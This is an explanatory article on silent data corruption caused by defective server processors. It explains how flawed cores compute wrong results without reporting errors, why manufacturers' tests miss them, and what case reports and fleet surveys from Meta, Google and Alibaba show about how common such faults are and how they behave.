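# Silent data corruption from faulty processors in large computing fleets

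## How a processor can compute a wrong answer without reporting an error

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when computer hardware produces a wrong result without any sign of an error. The program finishes, the error logs stay empty, and later computations use the wrong value. Engineers have long known that disks, memory chips and network links corrupt data, and they build checks against it. Since the late 2010s, operators of large data centres have found that a small share of their processors also sometimes miscalculate because of a physical flaw. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Facebook (now Meta), gives the example of a processor that multiplies 2 by 3 and returns 5, only under certain internal conditions and without logging an error. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of faulty processors at roughly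 one in a thousand.

### Cores, instructions and built-in alarms

A processor is a chip that contains cores, often dozens in a server. Each core runs a program by carrying out instructions, which are simple commands such as "load this number from memory" or "add these two numbers". Circuits inside the core, called execution units, do different kinds of work. One adds whole numbers, and another handles numbers with a fractional part. A vector unit applies a single instruction to several pieces of data in parallel (*Elzar*, a 2016 paper on fault tolerance).

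A flaw in one unit can leave the others intact, so a defective core may do most of its work correctly. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), a paper from Google, calls such cores "mercurial" and notes that a small change to a program can greatly affect how reliably it runs on one. The change may move work onto the flawed unit.

Servers use error-correcting code (ECC) to detect hardware errors in memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reliability, Availability and Serviceability (RAS)* gives the example of a memory module that stores 8 extra bits with every 64 bits of data. The memory controller calculates the extra bits when it writes the data and checks them when it reads the data back. A mismatch shows that some bits have changed. The controller can identify and restore a few changed bits, but if too many have changed, it can only report an uncorrected error.

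A machine check is the processor's report of a hardware error that its own circuits have detected. Intel's processors record these errors in special registers that the operating system can read. The kinds Intel lists include system bus errors, errors in caches (small, fast memories on the chip) and ECC (error-correcting code) errors. A corrected error leaves only a log entry. After an uncorrected error in a critical place, the only reliable way to avoid corrupting data is to halt or reboot the machine.

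These alarms mainly cover data that is being stored or moved. Dixit and colleagues note that ECC does not protect every data path in a server processor, and that the blocks that do the computing have very little error correction. An adder with a flawed wire outputs an ordinary-looking number, and there are no check bits to reveal the error. David Lerner, an engineer at Intel, told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that the defects behind silent errors are generally no different from those behind detectable ones. Whether an error is silent depends mostly on where the defect is.

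Most software assumes that a processor either works correctly or visibly stops. Engineers call this assumption fail-stop, and Schneider's 1984 paper *Byzantine Generals in Action* defines it strictly. A fail-stop processor halts before an erroneous change can become visible to other processors, which can detect that it has halted and read the part of its storage that survives.

The fail-stop assumption reduces the number of processors a reliable system needs. If an application needs N processors and up to f may fail, N + f fail-stop processors are enough, because a healthy one can take over the work of one that halts. Imitating a single fail-stop processor with real ones takes far more hardware. To survive k failures, Schneider's design runs k + 1 copies of the program and 2k + 1 copies of the storage, so surviving one failure takes two copies of the program and three of the storage. Schneider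 also observed that most fault-tolerance protocols assumed fail-stop processors, while most real processors were not even good approximations of them. Programmers could mostly ignore the difference because, according to Govindaraju, it stayed hidden from them for decades on processors that had passed their tests and ran within specification.

### Soft errors, design bugs and defects

A chip with no defect can still produce a wrong result because of a soft error, which is a one-off flip of a bit. The usual cause is a neutron from cosmic rays or an alpha particle from the chip's packaging that leaves a burst of charge in the silicon. This does not damage the hardware, and running the same computation again gives the right answer.

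Earlier research on silent corruption dealt mostly with soft errors, whose frequency engineers state as failures per billion hours of operation. Dixit and colleagues cite a rate of 114 for silent corruption in IBM's Power4 systems. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) ran test programs on processors that Google already knew were defective. They found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the second covers only defective chips under test, but they do show that errors from a defective chip recur, unlike soft errors.

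A design bug is a mistake in a chip's plan, so every chip of that model has it. The best-known case is the division bug in Intel's Pentium. In October 1994 a number theorist, Professor Nicely, found that three different Pentium computers calculated 1/824633702441 incorrectly, while older machines got it right. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of the chip's circuitry under a microscope, shows how this happened. The Pentium worked out a quotient digit by digit in base four, taking each digit from a lookup table with 2,048 entries. Digits could be negative, so if one step chose a digit slightly too large, the next step could compensate. Sixteen entries were missing. Eleven of these gaps did no harm, but the other five held 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later steps to correct. About one value in 9 billion triggered the bug. Intel eventually offered to replace the flawed chips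 for all customers, at a cost of $475 million.

A manufacturing defect affects one chip, and often only one of its cores, so another chip of the same model gives the right answer to the same problem. Vavelidou and colleagues note that defects usually affect different regions in different chips, and Semiconductor Engineering reports that the input values that trigger errors vary from one defective core to the next. Nobody can therefore publish a general list of dangerous inputs like the one that was possible for the Pentium.

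Repeating a suspect computation helps identify the cause of an error. If every chip of the same model gives the same wrong answer, the design is at fault. If only one chip does, that chip probably has a defect. An error that never recurs is only weak evidence of a soft error, because a defective chip can also give the right answer many times in a row.

### How a defect arises and stays hidden

Some defects are breaks in a wire or unwanted contacts between two wires, and many of these cause failures severe enough for tests to find. Marginal defects are harder to catch. Mitra and colleagues quote a definition of a marginal chip as one that fails at some combination of voltage, temperature and clock frequency within its specified range but works at others.

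The usual explanation is timing. A core's clock ticks billions of times a second. Between two ticks, signals must pass from one set of storage cells through a chain of logic gates to the next set. If a signal arrives late, the cell at the end can capture the wrong value, and the core continues computing with it.

Singh (2023), in *Silent Error Corruption*, explains how such a chain, or path, can be fast enough in one situation and too slow in another. Each transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, which varies randomly across a chip. The delay of a gate is roughly proportional to 1/(V − T), where V is the supply voltage and T is the threshold. To save power, processors sometimes run only about 150 millivolts above the normal threshold. If a transistor's threshold is 100 millivolts too high, the supply voltage exceeds it by only 50 millivolts instead of 150, and its gate takes three times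 as long. At 600 millivolts above the normal threshold, the same gate would be only a fifth slower than normal, so the chip might well pass a test at that voltage.

Singh gives the standard deviation of the threshold voltage as about 20 millivolts, so roughly 300 transistors in every billion have a threshold at least 100 millivolts too high. Most of these do no harm, but a chip fails when the total delay along some path exceeds the clock period, which can happen when several slow gates are on the same path.

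Whether a slow path causes an error also depends on the data. In a simple adder, adding 1 to 00000000 changes only the last bit, while adding 1 to 01111111 sends a carry through seven positions before the top bit settles. A late carry can make the second sum wrong but doesn't affect the first. Heat and brief dips in supply voltage also change the delays. "Just a little push in any one variable puts them over the edge," Adam Cron of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, told Semiconductor Engineering.

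Even a permanently active fault can give wrong answers only some of the time. In a simulation of a small open-source processor, Vavelidou and colleagues permanently turned on the signal that marks an instruction's first input as ready. They ran two identical multiplications shortly after the instruction that fetches their first input from memory. The first multiplication did not wait for the fetch to finish and used a placeholder zero. By the time the second one ran, the true value had arrived, so its answer was correct. The researchers argue that such defects are the most likely to get past a manufacturer's tests, because exposing them requires the right sequence of events as well as the right inputs.

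Chips also change with use. Ageing raises transistors' threshold voltages, and designers leave margins of voltage and speed to absorb this. A circuit path that had almost no margin when new may start to fail later. This slow wear differs from early-life failure, in which a weak chip passes its tests but begins to err within weeks or months. Mitra and colleagues attribute 29% of the defective chips that Google sent back to vendors for analysis to early-life failure, because those chips failed tests they had once passed. End-of-life wear is an unlikely cause, since the failures usually occur long before the end of the chips' expected lifetime.

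Researchers have not settled how much of the problem slow paths explain. Singh considers timing errors from random variation a significant contributor, while Mitra and colleagues treat marginal defects as one hypothesis among several. It is hard to say more from the latter's data because Google returned fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detected, picking those it thought most worth studying, and the vendor could not reproduce any fault in 36% of these cases.

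### Why the manufacturer's tests miss it

A defective chip that passes the manufacturer's tests and reaches a customer is called a test escape. Manufacturers test every server chip in more than one way. Scan tests load chosen bit patterns into the chip's internal storage cells and compare the result with the expected one. System-level tests run ordinary programs on the finished chip.

Neither method can cover every case. Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a 16-bit adder, which has 2³² possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion additions per second would take a little over four seconds. A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ pairs, and testing those at the same speed would take more than 10²² years. Even that would cover only one execution unit at one voltage and one temperature, and it would not account for what the core was doing just before.

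Tests for timing faults leave even larger gaps. Singh estimates that manufacturers apply at most about a million timing tests to chips with many billions of paths, so the chance of testing one isolated slow path is extremely small. System-level tests exercise far more of the chip, but nobody has a systematic way to calculate which faults a given program would expose. Engineers can calculate this for scan tests using simplified models of how circuits fail, but the models fit real defects poorly. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, among the chips that scan tests find with defects unrelated to timing, over 90% have defects the models cannot account for, so the tests catch most of these chips by luck.

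Longer testing would help, but it costs more money. Mitra and colleagues write that manufacturers often consider it impractical to test each chip for more than several minutes, while Semiconductor Engineering gives 40 to 60 minutes as typical for the system-level test of a server chip. Both times are very short compared with the years a chip is then in use.

### Why a computation is harder to check than a stored file

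Disks and network links should output exactly the bits they receive, which makes their output easy to check. The sender calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the data, and the receiver recalculates it and compares the two. Comparing checksums of the input and output can't verify a computation, because the output is supposed to differ from the input and the correct output usually isn't known in advance.

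Suppose a program adds 1,250 and 375 on a defective core, which gets one bit wrong and returns 1,609 instead of 1,625. The program then computes a simple checksum by adding the digits of the result, 1 + 6 + 0 + 9 = 16, and writes the result and the checksum to disk. A year later, another program reads them, adds up the digits, gets 16 and accepts 1,609. If the disk had changed the number to 1,608, the digits would have added up to 15 and the program would have detected the error. The checksum can reveal changes made after the first program stored the number, but not an error in the original addition. A more elaborate checksum computed at the same point would have the same limitation.

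A check that starts from the inputs can catch the error. Casting out nines, an old method for checking sums by hand, compares remainders after division by 9. The inputs 1,250 and 375 leave remainders of 8 and 6, which add up to 14, and 14 leaves 5. The correct sum, 1,625, also leaves 5, but the incorrect 1,609 leaves 7. This works because addition preserves remainders, but few whole programs have a similar property. A more general check is to run the computation twice and compare the results, which roughly doubles the work. This check fails if both runs produce the same wrong answer, which can happen when they use the same defective core.

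### From errors caught at once to errors never caught

A wrong bit inside a core often does no harm, because the program multiplies it by zero or never uses it. When it does have an effect, Govindaraju ranks the possible outcomes in order of increasing risk:

1. Software catches the error almost at once. A check in the program fails, or the program tries to read memory that does not belong to it and the operating system stops it. The inputs are usually still available, so the program can try again, preferably on another core.
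2. The processor raises a machine check. This is more disruptive, since it can bring down everything running on the machine, but the operator at least learns that the hardware may be at fault.
3. Someone discovers the wrong answer too late to repeat the computation. By then other machines may have used the result, or the program may have deleted its inputs.
4. Nobody ever discovers it.

The same defective chip can crash one program and silently corrupt the output of another. In *Defect Mechanisms Responsible for Silent Data Errors*, an Intel study of faulty devices, Shamsa and Lerner (2024) note that many faults missed by the machine-check circuits still stop the work, for example by crashing the application. They are more concerned about the faults that leave the application running.

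Opinions differ on how much damage these silent errors do. Mitra and colleagues call them a critical threat, because one bad chip can spoil computations on other machines, and a single corrupted security key can make data inaccessible. On the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architecture, Dimitris Gizopoulos of the University of Athens accepts that the problem is real but thinks some speakers exaggerate it. Gizopoulos points out that operators have counted defective chips, not wrong results. No one has a reliable estimate of the number of wrong results, which depends on how often programs use the flawed circuit while the defect is active.

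## Case reports of wrong results traced to one faulty core

Engineers at Meta, Google and Alibaba have published accounts of wrong results in live services that they traced to defective processors. The symptoms first looked like software bugs or damaged files, and finding the real cause often took weeks or months.

### Missing files at Meta

Dixit and colleagues give the most detailed account. Meta compresses files that nobody is reading and decompresses them on request, millions of times a day. It did this with Spark, which spreads a large data-processing job over many machines. After some jobs, files were missing from the output database, but the system and kernel logs showed no errors.

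In one case, a program calculated each file's size before decompressing it and continued only if the size was greater than zero. On one machine, this calculation sometimes returned 0 for a file that had contents, so the program skipped the file and wrote nothing to the database. According to Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale*, a summary of the case, applications then could not recover some of their files, and the query system reported data loss.

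The engineers narrowed the problem down in stages:

1. They reduced a query that ran on many machines to a job that failed on a single machine.
2. This job split its work among several threads, which can run on different cores, and it failed only sporadically. When the engineers ran it as a single thread, it failed consistently for certain input values on one core, number 59.
3. They found the operation that failed. The program, written in the language Scala, was raising 1.1 to a power and dropping the digits after the decimal point.
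4. They translated the program into assembly, a readable form of the processor's own instructions, and cut it from about 430,000 lines to about 60 that still produced the error.

On core 59, Int(1.1⁵³) always came out as 0, although the correct answer is 156. Int(1.1⁵²), with an exponent only one smaller, correctly gave 142. The engineers also found errors with other exponents, including a negative one:

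| Calculation | Result on the defective core | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Int[(1.1)³] | 0 | 1 |
| Int[(1.1)¹⁰⁷] | 32809 | 26854 |
| Int[(1.1)⁻³] | 1 | 0 |

Spark's code probably explains why a file size involved a power of 1.1. To save space, Spark records the size of some intermediate data as a single byte, x, and later estimates the size as 1.1ˣ.

The second row of the table is in some ways more worrying than the zeros, because a size of 32809 is 22% too large but still passes the check for an empty file. Meta reports that such errors led to decompressed files of the wrong size, some cut short without an end-of-file marker.

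The fourth stage was necessary because Scala code does not show which instructions a core carries out. A compiler first turns the code into bytecode, an intermediate form, and another program translates the bytecode into processor instructions while the job runs. Only the assembly version let the engineers see what core 59 was doing when it failed.

When Meta added the short program to its detection tools, additional machines failed it, so core 59 was not the only core that got this calculation wrong.

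### Unreadable, lost and inconsistent data at Google

At Google, a large data-analysis system started to give wrong answers after engineers modified a low-level library, a collection of basic routines that many programs share. Govindaraju reports that the new code was correct but made servers use some previously rare instructions much more often. A small group of machines repeatedly produced the errors because their processors carried out those instructions incorrectly.

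Programmers often look for a bug by undoing recent changes until the problem goes away, which could have misled them in this case. Restoring the old library would have removed most of the errors and seemed to prove that the new one was faulty. The same code worked on most machines, which was a better clue to the cause.

Another defective core made mistakes in AES, a standard encryption method. The core could correctly decrypt data it had encrypted itself, but decrypting the same data on any healthy core produced gibberish.

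Two errors by the same core can cancel out. Suppose a cipher encrypts a number by adding 3 and decrypts it by subtracting 3, but a defective core always uses 4 instead. That core encrypts 10 as 14 and decrypts 14 as 10, so the error stays hidden until a healthy core decrypts 14 as 11. AES is far more complicated, but the same thing can happen if a core makes a consistent mistake in both directions.

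Tests for defective processors can also miss such a fault. Vavelidou and colleagues note that some existing test programs encrypt data, decrypt it and compare the result with the original. Google's defective core would have passed this test if it did both the encryption and the decryption. The fault could also make data permanently unreadable if an operator discarded the processor before anyone noticed the problem. To recover the data, engineers would have to work out the processor's exact mistake and imitate it in software.

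Govindaraju also describes a storage system that lost data during garbage collection, which frees space by deleting data that nothing refers to any longer. Errors from a defective core caused the system to delete data that was still in use. A wrong result is particularly harmful in garbage collection because the program then deletes the only evidence of the error.

In another case, a defective core corrupted a database index, the structure a database uses to find records quickly. The database kept several copies on different machines. A query returned a wrong answer only if it went to the affected copy, so a user who repeated it could get the correct answer even though the index was still corrupted.

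Google's accounts are much shorter than Meta's. They describe the symptoms but give no input values or step-by-step trace, so outsiders cannot check the diagnoses the way they can check Meta's.

### False alarms and broken lookups at Alibaba

*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three cases at Alibaba Cloud. In the first, a storage application kept reporting that users' data did not match its checksum. After weeks of debugging, engineers found that one processor sometimes gave a wrong result for an instruction used to calculate checksums.

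When a faulty processor miscalculates a checksum, the data itself can be sound, but the false alarm still does harm. Wang and colleagues write that wrong checksums on a few processors caused an application to treat requests as damaged and ask for them again so often that the whole service slowed down. In one incident, a single faulty processor caused a service to report invalid data 26 times in about 4.5 hours.

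The second case also produced mismatched checksums, but the checksum calculation was correct. One thread wrote data and its checksum to shared memory, and a second thread read them. Each core keeps copies of recently used memory in its cache, and the hardware must prevent a core from using an outdated copy after another core changes the original. This mechanism, called cache coherence, sometimes failed on the faulty processor, so the second thread received an inconsistent mixture, such as new data with an old checksum. A test of one core's arithmetic would not find this defect, because the error occurs only when threads share data.

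The third case involved a hash map that a program used to keep track of its metadata, the information it stores about other data. A hash map is a table in which a program finds an item's place by calculating a number, the hash, from the item's name. A faulty processor sometimes calculated the wrong hash, so the program looked in the wrong place. These errors sometimes triggered the program's assertions, which are checks that stop it when something supposedly impossible happens.

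The checks in these programs were written to catch damaged data or programming mistakes. They revealed the hardware faults by accident, and none identified the processor as the cause. Alibaba's engineers began to suspect particular machines because they had higher error rates than other servers.

### How suspicion becomes proof

Govindaraju reports that deeper investigation confirmed about half of the suspicions that Google's engineers raised about particular cores. The rest were a mix of false accusations and problems that investigators could not reproduce reliably, so some of the unconfirmed cores may also have been defective.

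Google later automated part of this detective work. Mitra and colleagues describe a rule based on crashes of the kernel, the central part of the operating system. In the example they give, a core comes under suspicion if all of the following are true within 30 days:

- The machine's kernel has crashed at least five times.
- At least 80% of the crashes happened on that core.
- The crashes occurred in at least three different kernel functions.

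The last condition helps to exclude software bugs, which tend to cause crashes in the same function each time. Further tests showed that more than 70% of the cores that met the rule caused silent data corruption. Fewer than 10% were false positives, and the remaining cases were unclear. The 70% figure is not directly comparable with the lower one for human suspicions, because the earlier figure covers suspicions with many different origins and Google's tests improved in the years between.

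Proving that a chip is defective can take experts several months, according to Mitra and colleagues. One reason is that the visible failure may come billions of clock cycles after the original error, about a second on a modern processor, which is too many for engineers to reconstruct every step in between. Another is that locks between threads, interruptions from other devices, voltage and temperature can change from one run to the next.

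Alibaba traced three puzzling error patterns to heat. One defective core made errors only when other cores were busy. The other cores did not share the faulty component, but they did share a cooling device, so work on them made the defective core hotter. A second processor failed one test only if another test had run first and warmed it up. On a third, some errors became less frequent after an update to the test software. The tests themselves had not changed, but the updated software was more efficient and produced less heat. An engineer who ran only the later test, or only the updated software, could easily have judged a defective processor healthy.

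Even when a fault recurs, finding the responsible instruction is difficult. Wang and colleagues counted how often different test programs used each instruction and compared the programs that failed with those that passed. On two processors, every test that used a particular arctangent instruction could reproduce the errors, and every other test passed. On another processor, only two of the seven tests that used a known defective instruction failed. The researchers suggest that heavy use is one of the triggers, since the failing tests used the instruction several orders of magnitude more often than the others did.

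Vavelidou and colleagues found that how often a program uses a faulty instruction is a poor guide to whether it will expose the defect. In 13 of 22 servers whose defects only one test program had exposed, another program used the failing instruction more often without revealing an error. The instructions that ran beforehand seemed to matter more. This weakens the case for blaming an instruction because it is common in failing programs, though the arctangent result is harder to dismiss because it separated every failing test from every passing one.

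The same researchers tried to reduce failures to short programs, as Meta had done. They took single instructions and blocks of up to 182 instructions that had failed in longer tests, and ran them on each core for 100 hours, using both the original failing inputs and random ones. Only one server made errors on a single instruction, which multiplied numbers in an 80-bit format. One more failed on a short block. The other servers they tested made no errors in either experiment, although longer programs had exposed their defects.

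Meta's engineers isolated their fault unusually well, reducing it to 60 lines of code. Faults that can be isolated like this are easier to explain and publish, so case reports may make defective cores seem more predictable than they are.

### Why the cases do not show how common the problem is

These incidents leave little doubt that defective processors can corrupt and destroy real data. Meta's engineers reproduced the wrong calculation on one core, and the manufacturer confirmed that the processors identified in Alibaba's study were faulty. It is much harder to infer from these cases how often this happens, because engineers only trace errors that somebody has noticed.

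The published cases probably overrepresent defects that cause frequent errors or obvious damage. People notice missing files and failed checksums, but they usually miss a slightly wrong number in a long report. They will probably investigate a service that raises 26 false alarms in an afternoon, but might dismiss a single alarm as a glitch.

Applications may expose only a small share of defective machines. Mitra and colleagues report that, for one type of server at Google, checks inside important software services found only 10% of the defective machines that the company detected. Google found the rest through tests or by analysing crashes and other suspicious events. The 10% counts only machines that those other methods had missed, so applications might eventually have exposed more if Google had not been testing. The total excludes defective machines that Google has not yet found.

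A list of incidents also does not show how many healthy processors ran the same work, so it cannot be used to calculate a defect rate. To estimate that rate, operators have to test large numbers of machines that nobody suspects.

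## Fleet surveys of how many CPUs are defective and how they fail

Google, Meta and Alibaba have run test programs with known answers on large fleets and published the results. Their more exact figures range from about four to ten defective processors per ten thousand, but the companies did not all count the same thing.

### What each company counted

Google's first estimate, by Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues in *Cores that don't count* (2021), was a few defective cores per several thousand machines. In the same year, Dixit and colleagues reported that tests on hundreds of thousands of Meta's machines over more than 18 months had found hundreds of defective CPUs. Meta's figures could mean a rate as low as about 2 per ten thousand machines (200 in 900,000) or as high as 45 per ten thousand (900 in 200,000).

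Alibaba was the first to give an exact rate. Wang and colleagues tested over one million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months, starting in January 2021. They used 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer and found that 3.61 in every ten thousand processors caused silent corruption. The paper writes this rate as 3.61‱, which some secondary accounts have misprinted as 3.61%, a hundred times too high.

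Two later figures are higher. In a 2025 engineering post, Meta reported about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for soft errors. Meta linked the increase to denser circuits in AI accelerators, so it is unclear how well the figure describes CPUs. Mitra and colleagues also estimated in 2025 that about 1,000 in every million of Google's chips cause silent corruption. The rates for 11 computing platforms ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million.

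| Survey | What it counted | Result | Per ten thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021 | Defective cores per machine | A few per several thousand | No exact figure |
| Meta, 2021 | Defective CPUs per machine | Hundreds in hundreds of thousands | No exact figure |
| Alibaba, 2023 | Defective CPUs per CPU | 361 per million | 3.61 |
| Meta, 2025 | Faults per device | About 1 per thousand | About 10 |
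| Google, 2025 | Corrupting chips per chip | About 1,000 per million | About 10 |

### When Alibaba found the defects, and in which chips

Alibaba tests its processors at four stages:

| Stage | Defective processors found, per ten thousand |
|---|---|
| After delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| After delivery to the data centre | 0.18 |
| After reinstallation of the system software | 2.306 |
| Regular tests of machines in service | 0.348 |

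The first three stages, which Alibaba calls pre-production testing, found 3.262 defective processors per ten thousand, or 90% of the total. The processors that failed the regular tests had all passed the earlier stages, and some had also passed several rounds of regular tests before failing. Each round takes about two weeks for a group of machines and months for the whole fleet.

The name "pre-production" is a little misleading, because reinstallation tests take place after a processor has first been deployed, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in their extended 2024 study, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects*. These tests can catch faults that developed during use, and they can run for longer than the regular tests because the machine is out of service. Only the first two stages come before any use, and they found 0.956 faulty processors per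 ten thousand, or 26% of the total.

This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Google's results. On one of Google's server platforms, testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines, according to Mitra and colleagues. Alibaba's 26% is the fairer figure to compare this with, but the comparison is still rough, because Google's 12% comes from a few days of testing after installation and its total of defective machines includes those whose defects cause only crashes.

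The 2024 study also looked at how old 80 processors were when they were found to be faulty. Of the faults that developed after deployment, 94% appeared within three years, many in the first few weeks. Alibaba gives its processors most of their work in the first three years and retires them after about five. Older chips therefore have fewer opportunities to fail a test, so these figures don't show that they are safer.

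Rates also varied more than a hundredfold between chip designs at Alibaba, from 0.082 to 9.29 per ten thousand. The exact ratio is uncertain because Alibaba tested hundreds of thousands of chips of each design, so the lowest rate represents fewer than ten defective chips.

Newer designs were no better than older ones. Google found no clear improvement over four generations either, although manufacturers now test their chips more. Its newest platform had a fairly low rate of 625 per million, but those chips had had the least time to develop faults or fail a test.

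### Why the surveys disagree

Reported defect rates differ partly because they use different units. If a fleet of 10,000 machines, each with two 32-core processors, has seven defective cores in seven different machines, its defect rate is 7 per ten thousand machines, 3.5 per ten thousand processors or 0.11 per ten thousand cores. Google's 2021 estimate is the number of defective cores per machine, while Alibaba's rate is the share of processors that are defective.

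A survey can count only the defects that its methods expose. Alibaba found some faulty processors that its 633 tests missed, and these made errors only when several threads competed in complicated ways. Mitra and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds and warn that a platform's measured rate may be low because its tests are immature. Google's crash analysis can expose defects that routine tests would miss.

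The companies also require different evidence before they call a chip defective. Alibaba counted only processors whose faults the manufacturer had confirmed. Google requires a bug-free program that produces silent errors on the machine. In a later study, Meta counted any device that had corrupted data at least once, in a test or in normal service.

Differences in observation time also make the surveys harder to compare. Alibaba found 3.61 defective CPUs per ten thousand over 32 months. Dividing that figure by the length of the study would not give a yearly rate, because the first round of tests also finds defects that had built up before the study began. Defects in Google's older platforms have had more years to appear, and Google's tests improved during that time.

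Finally, Alibaba bought all the surveyed processors from one manufacturer, while Google's figures cover several. Designs within Alibaba's fleet differed so much that a threefold difference between the two companies is not surprising. In most large fleets, between a few and about twenty processors per ten thousand probably cause silent corruption, but the surveys cannot show which company has the better chips.

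### The claim that defects exceed the industry's target tenfold

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips at Google are test escapes. This total includes chips that crash or report errors and early-life failures, as well as chips that silently corrupt data. The researchers say the industry expects at most 100 to 500 per million over a chip's lifetime, so their estimate is at least ten times the target.

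The 5,000 is an estimate of how many chips vendors replaced because of manufacturing defects. Google left out replacements for other reasons, such as design bugs and problems with analogue circuits. Most replaced chips never receive a full diagnosis, because it costs too much, so some may be in the wrong category. Outsiders cannot check how Google separated the causes.

The narrower figure of 1,000 is stronger evidence that manufacturers are missing the target. It includes only chips that Google tested extensively and observed silently corrupting data, yet it is twice the upper limit for defects of every kind. Alibaba's 361 per million is within the target range, but it leaves out defective chips that never corrupt data silently. The claim of a tenfold excess therefore depends on Google's data, although Alibaba's results do not contradict it.

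### The chance of a defect in a large system

Even a low defect rate matters when a job uses many processors. For example, if each of a system's 16,384 processors independently has a chance p of being defective, the chance that at least one is defective is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶³⁸⁴.

| Defect rate used | Expected number of defective processors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 3.61‱ (all of Alibaba's tests) | 5.9 | 99.7% |
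| 0.348‱ (regular tests only) | 0.57 | 43% |

The first row roughly describes a system with no screening. The second describes one whose owner has removed every chip that fails a pre-production test, but not those that only the regular tests would find. Early screening helps a great deal in this example, but the owner still has slightly less than a 50% chance of having at least one defective processor.

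These percentages are only a guide. A large system often uses a single processor model, whose defect rate may differ from Alibaba's average. The chance of at least one defective processor would be 13% at the rate of Alibaba's best design and almost 100% at the rate of its worst. The calculation also leaves out defects that no test has found, and a defective processor may never affect the job.

### Which parts fail

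Alibaba kept 27 of its faulty processors for close study and returned the others to the manufacturer. Wang and colleagues ran tens of millions of tests on the 27 and recorded more than ten thousand silent errors. These came from five features of the processors:

- ordinary arithmetic and logic
- vector operations
- floating-point calculation, which handles numbers with a fractional part
- cache coherence
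- transactional memory, which lets a thread make several changes to memory as one all-or-nothing step

Nineteen of the processors made errors in calculation, and the other eight failed to keep shared memory consistent. No processor did both.

The five features may be the ones where a defect is most likely to stay silent, rather than the ones most likely to contain defects. A fault in a part that the operating system uses constantly would probably crash the machine, so Alibaba would not have counted it as silent corruption. Manufacturers may also find defects in other features more easily and remove those chips before selling them, according to the 2024 study.

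About half of the faulty processors had only one bad core, and in the other half every core was affected. A defect in a shared component, such as a cache, can explain some of these cases, but in others the same private component was faulty in every core. Those cores failed the same tests, though sometimes at rates that differed by several orders of magnitude. Wang and colleagues suspect problems in both design and manufacturing, so some of these chips may not be clear examples of either a design defect or a manufacturing defect.

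Google rarely sees processors with more than one defective core. Alibaba's researchers think their tests are better at finding coherence problems, which often involve all the cores. If they are right, comparing the two fleets by defective cores could give a very different result from comparing them by defective processors.

The defects also varied in how many cores and tests they affected. One 16-core processor failed 25 tests, including matrix calculations, checksums and text handling, and all of its cores were defective. Another had a single defective core that failed only one test, a matrix calculation with 64-bit floating-point numbers, so an operator who left out that test would have declared the processor healthy.

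On one processor in the 2024 study, 16% of 7,205 recorded errors were crashes rather than silent corruption, and in one test crashes made up 60%. In another case, a faulty hashing instruction corrupted application data and crashed the operating system, which used the same instruction.

### What the wrong numbers look like

Most errors in floating-point results were small. Computers store a floating-point number in three parts, much like scientific notation: a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that holds the digits. A standard 64-bit number has 52 fraction bits. Flipping the 20th fraction bit changes the value by at most about one part in a million, while flipping an exponent bit changes it by at least a factor of two.

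On Alibaba's faulty processors, the flipped bits in floating-point results were mostly in the fraction. Wang and colleagues found that 99.9% of wrong 64-bit floating-point results were off by less than 0.02%. For 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have only 23 fraction bits, about 80% were off by less than 5%. Relative errors were much larger for integers, because flipping one bit can greatly change a small number. For example, flipping the bit worth 64 turns 5 into 69. About 40% of the wrong 32-bit integers were off by more than 100%.

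The researchers suggest two reasons why the fraction is affected most. The circuits that calculate it are more complex than those for the exponent, and it occupies most of the bits. Small errors are hard to catch with software that only checks whether a result is plausible. They may not matter in some programs but can matter in finance or self-driving cars.

Large errors do occur, however. The 2024 study added three processors to the sample. In the original sample, every wrong result in an 80-bit floating-point format was off by less than 0.002%, but in the larger sample only 95% were. A few calculations returned "not a number", a special value that normally marks an invalid operation. With so few processors, each new one can noticeably change the results, especially since a chip that makes thousands of errors counts for more in the totals than one that rarely fails.

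The errors were also less random than those that radiation causes. The researchers compared each incorrect result with the correct one and recorded which bits differed. If the correct result was 10110010 and the processor returned 10111010, the recorded pattern would be 00001000. They looked for patterns that appeared in more than 5% of the errors from one test on one processor.

Such repeated patterns were common, even when the inputs were completely different. In 59% of the test-processor combinations that the 2024 study presents, they accounted for more than half of the errors. Most of these patterns had a single flipped bit, but some had two or more. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators could treat flips in the same positions across several logged errors as a clue that a defective processor may be responsible.

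The 2024 study sorts the errors into four kinds according to where the flips occur:

- **Near the low end of the number.** This resembles the pattern that earlier research found for signals that arrive too late.
- **Near the middle.** Earlier studies of registers, the small storage cells inside a core, found a similar pattern.
- **At a few specific bits.** A manufacturing defect that affects only one bit could produce this.
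- **Spread evenly.** This can happen when a program calculates a hash or checksum, because a small error early in the calculation scrambles the whole result.

The location of an error is not enough to identify the physical fault, because the program can spread the error after it occurs. Still, the variety suggests that silent corruption has several physical causes.

These findings conflict with common models of soft errors, which assume that bits flip independently and with equal probability. Protections designed for soft errors may work less well against a defective core. *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, a 2026 article by Wang and Zhang in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that many existing models and protections are inefficient partly because their assumptions do not match what operators observe. Both researchers worked on the Alibaba study,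 so the article is not independent confirmation.

### How heat and workload change the error rate

Some defective processors make errors constantly, while others do so only under particular conditions. Wang and colleagues measured how often each failing combination of test and processor produced errors. The rates ranged from one error in 100 minutes to hundreds per minute, and about half produced more than one error a minute.

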